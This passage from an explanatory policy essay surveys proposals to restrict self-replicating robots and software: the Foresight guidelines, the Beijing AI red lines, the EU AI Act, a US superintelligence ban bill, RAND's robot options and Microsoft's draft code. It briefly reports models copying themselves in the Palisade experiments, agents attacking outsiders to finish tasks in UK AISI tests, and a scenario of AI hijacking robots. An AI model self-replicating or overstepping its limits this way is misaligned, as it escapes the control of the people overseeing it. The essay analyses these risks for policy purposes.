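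Other proposed rules would limit the harm if somebody broke that one. One would require a replicator that carries its own plans to encrypt them so that any copying error turns the whole plan into nonsense. Every mutation would then be fatal, so the machines could not evolve. Another would require replicating systems to keep records that investigators could use to trace the copies.

Nobody checks whether anyone follows the guidelines. The guidelines suggest rewarding compliance, for example with cheaper insurance for certified companies, and denying advanced technology to developers who refuse to comply. Freitas and Merkle report that the nanotechnology company Zyvex became the first corporate supporter in June 2000, but both of them worked there, so the endorsement was not very independent. Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines might be slightly too cautious, but said people could relax them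 later, as they had relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA.

In May 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a nanotechnology bill that would have required a study of whether self-replicating machines, and their release into nature, needed safety standards. The final law required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly could be used in manufacturing. Foresight's rule has burdened researchers very little, and nobody is known to have broken it, but nobody has yet been able to build the machine it forbids.

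### When restraint is easiest

These cases suggest that a restriction is more likely to hold when its target is narrow, few people can do the forbidden work, there is little money in it, and outsiders can see violations. This is only a rough guide, because there are few cases and two of them have not had a real test.

The Biological Weapons Convention had a narrow target and banned something with no commercial value. But any country with good laboratories could break it, and the Soviet Union could disguise its weapons work as vaccine research. The biologists who restricted their own gene-splicing research in 1974 were a small community who relied on a few funders and published their results, so a breach was hard to conceal. The technique was about to become very profitable, but they gave up only a few experiments, most for a short time.

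Robotics as a whole meets none of the conditions. Thousands of laboratories and companies in many countries work on it, and nearly all want robots for ordinary jobs. Inspectors would struggle to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, a difficulty that Joy acknowledged. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a study for RAND by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), concluded that broad bans on robots are unlikely to be desirable or feasible except in the most sensitive settings.

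A robot system with very high closure would be a much better target for restrictions. It would need mines, smelters and chip plants, so few organisations could build one, and they could hardly hide it. Delivery records might show how much of its own equipment the system made, though satellite photographs would not. If it kept adding machinery while buying less from outside, its closure would be rising. Such a system would meet every condition for restriction except low commercial value, because it would be commercially valuable.

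Self-copying software is harder to restrict than either. Anyone can download a capable model, and a copy on a rented computer looks much like any other AI program. If it can earn money or break into systems for its user, some people will want to run it even if that is illegal.

### Proposals about copying

Most current proposals on self-replication are about software. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on several "red lines" for AI. One is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This red line covers exact copies as well as new systems of similar or greater ability.

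The Beijing statement has no legal force. Its main difficulty is that it forbids an ability that released models already have, such as the Qwen models that copied themselves in the Palisade experiments. Criminals can instruct such models to copy themselves, just as researchers did. A rule against only unapproved copying would be easier for honest companies to follow, but it would not stop people who downloaded a model and approved the copying themselves.

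The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a binding law on self-copying. Its preamble lists models making copies of themselves among the risks to consider. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. It does not prohibit models that can copy themselves, and it leaves much of the assessment to the company that wants to sell the model.

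In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered AI that matched human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

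The bill also bans any system that displays even one of six "precursor" traits. Five of them are the capacities to

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research
- get round restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

Self-replication is not one of these five traits, but an AI that broke into other computers to install copies of itself would display the hacking trait. A robot that built copies of itself by following a simple program might display none of the five.

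Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes the strongest objection to this list. The sponsors said that today's models can automate research and hack into computers, so by their own description the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. Reason also points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Supporters might reply that they want to stop models with these abilities. But the bill's title describes a ban on something that does not yet exist, and voters who support that may not want to lose the tools they have.

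The think tank ITIF (2026) objected that a ban would sacrifice medical and scientific progress, as well as lower costs for families. Casar answered part of this objection by saying the bill would not pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs. Even the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on these dangers, asked for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

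The bill has not become law. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and thought it might attract some Republicans. This would be closer to the narrow bans that have held before, but it would need to define recursive self-improvement. Reason notes that the present bill uses the term only once and does not define it.

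The *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a bill from Rep. Sherman's office, describes a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology that would pay for research on how to detect and prevent self-replication, self-preservation and ambition in AI. The bill would not forbid anything, so a company could ignore the results, but inspectors would need such methods before they could enforce a ban.

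### RAND's options for robots

Vermeer and colleagues consider robots as well as software. They worry about artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person) controlling agile robots with skilful hands. An enemy, or the AI itself, might take over millions of these robots through a single software update. In one scenario, robots and driverless vehicles carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads to emergency services.

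The options Vermeer and colleagues set out include a ban on general AI in the software that controls mobile robots. These robots would use narrower AI to find their way and do their tasks. General AI would need a person's authorisation and supervision to write or download control software for a robot. Robots would receive updates only while parked and plugged into an authorised charging station. Manufacturers would leave out any strength, speed, sensors or computing power that a robot didn't need for its job, because a hijacked vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hijacked humanoid. Vermeer and colleagues would also ban all civilian use of armed, generally capable robots.

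These are policy suggestions without legal force. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge the main objection, that the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it valuable. They also expect that some manufacturers would obey the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, and that inspectors could not keep up with so many robots.

The proposed options address hijacking, and most would not prevent self-replication. A factory whose robots used narrow AI and took updates only by cable could still build more robots of the same kind. One possible exception is a suggested ban on fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials. If regulators counted self-replicating machines as hazardous, they could apply the same reasoning to a factory that copied itself.

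Protection against hijacking may also conflict with protection against runaway copying. Vermeer and colleagues would block most wireless signals to a working robot so that nobody could take it over. In the broadcast architecture, a machine can copy itself only while it receives such signals. A robot that received none would have to carry all its instructions. Vermeer and colleagues propose an exception for an encrypted channel used by an authorised human controller. This could reconcile the two protections if the robot stopped whenever the channel carried no signal.

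### No known law on robots that copy themselves

No national law or treaty is known to specifically restrict physical self-replication by robots. Freitas and Merkle were still calling for one in 2004, and Freitas's proposed moratorium on foraging replicators never became law. In most places, a laboratory could repeat the Robotic Budding experiment with self-made parts without a special permit, as long as it followed the ordinary rules on workplace safety and hazardous materials.

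Some general laws would apply to larger systems. A self-expanding factory on Earth would need land, planning permission and mining rights for each new plant, and its owner would be liable for damage. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires governments to authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space. An American company would therefore legally need its government's approval to send a self-replicating factory to the Moon, although the treaty sets no standard for how much of itself the factory may build.

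This gap is understandable, because legislators rarely write laws about machines that nobody can make. But it also means that the first company to come close to building one could decide for itself how much its machines depend on outside supplies.

### Proposals about autonomy

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. The most widely supported approach would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used without breaking the laws of war, and regulate the rest. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution supporting further talks. The Secretary-General had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but none is in force.

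The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Some military powers argue that the existing laws of war are enough. Verification would also be hard, since an army could change a weapon's software so that it no longer waits for approval. The same forum banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies relied on them. That ban was narrow and the weapons had limited military value, whereas several armies now regard autonomy as essential. A treaty on weapons would also not cover civilian robots.

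The EU's AI Act, which exempts military systems, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, including some systems used in hiring, policing and essential infrastructure. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it, and developers must help them remain aware of automation bias. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but the oversight duties were not due to apply until August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until 2028.

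The main objection to these duties is that a law can give somebody the authority to overrule a machine but can't make them use it well. A stricter rule could require companies to test the overseers, for example by inserting known errors and publishing how many the overseers caught.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face wanted to rule out full autonomy. They distinguished levels of autonomy, from programs in which the model's output has no effect on what happens next to agents that write and run new code without human limits. They argued that risks to people grow as people give up more control, because a system's mistakes can then turn into actions before anyone notices. They cited a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that thousands of Soviet missiles were on their way. People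 found that the warning was wrong by checking it against other systems.

The proposal is an academic argument with no legal status. Its main weakness is that risk does not always grow with autonomy. The relays that protect power lines would be more dangerous if they needed a person's approval to act, and a tired operator can be more dangerous than a reliable program. The argument is much stronger for actions that nobody can reverse, such as firing a missile or releasing a replicator, than for autonomy in general. Companies already sell agents that write and run their own code, so a ban would have to specify which limits keep such an agent from counting as fully autonomous.

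Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026, according to THE Journal. The code puts human control ahead of a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than get round the rules. The last requirement addresses a failure in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, where agents attacked outsiders to finish a task.

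Microsoft's code is voluntary, and the company had not yet used the draft to train any model. It plans to use a revised version from 2027. Because Microsoft can rewrite the code, competition could lead the company to weaken it just when following it begins to cost money. The code also describes how models should behave, but it is not evidence that they behave that way.

### Four ways to regulate self-replicating robots

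Governments could ban the whole field, ban particular designs, license the riskier systems or add no new rules. The table compares these options for robots that could copy themselves.

| Option | What it would prevent | What it would miss | What people would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on robotics research | open work towards such robots, in countries that enforced the ban | secret work and countries that refused to join | better robots for surgery, farming, factories and care, and much work on defences |
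| Ban on specific designs | open development of robots that gather materials and copy themselves without help | systems just inside the limit, and harm done by ordinary robots | mainly factories and mines that could expand by themselves |
| Licensing | careless designs and systems that only their owner could stop | builders who never applied | time, money and some small companies |
| No new rule | only what existing law already deters | most new dangers, until after the first harm | nothing at first |

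A ban on the whole field would prevent the most harm if every country obeyed it. In Freitas and Merkle, the law professor Glenn Reynolds warns against such bans by pointing to Britain's 1875 restrictions on private experiments with explosives and rockets, which he blames for German missiles later falling on London rather than British missiles on Germany. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the German army paid for the V-2 and the law did not stop the British army from doing something similar, though it did hamper British rocket enthusiasts in the 1930s. Still, a country that gave up robotics would lose far more than Britain lost by restricting amateur rocketry, and its rivals would have an obvious reason to continue.

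A ban on specific designs would cost companies little at the moment because nobody sells a robot that gets its materials and energy from its surroundings. Its success would depend on how the law defined self-replication. If the law banned only complete self-replication, a company could avoid the ban by buying one trivial part from outside. If it set a limit of, say, 95 per cent closure (the share of its own parts that a system can make), inspectors would have to decide whether to measure by weight, by value or by the number of parts. A factory that bought only its chips might be above the limit by weight and far below it by value.

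Licensing could avoid some of this if regulators asked who can stop the system. A regulator might approve a highly self-sufficient factory on condition that it always depended on a separate company for one essential part, such as its control chips, and that the company would withhold the part on the regulator's order. The owner would keep most of the economic benefit. The factory could still run until its stock of the part ran out, so the licence would also have to limit that stock.

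Vermeer and colleagues want dedicated institutions for robots and cite the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, as an imperfect precedent. Licensing suits aircraft because a few large companies build them and crashes are public. Factories that can make most of their own parts would probably also have few builders and public accidents. Licensing would work much less well for self-copying software, because anyone who has downloaded a model can run it without applying for a license. Governments could still license the companies that release such models or rent out powerful computers.

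The case for no new rule depends on how much warning people would get. If a robot factory took a year to double, a government could pass a law after the first one appeared and still face only a handful of them. The same delay could be disastrous with a mirror bacterium, and software copies could spread around the world before officials could meet. Waiting may also make a ban harder to pass, because a ban on self-expanding factories would eliminate no jobs today but might later mean closing profitable plants.
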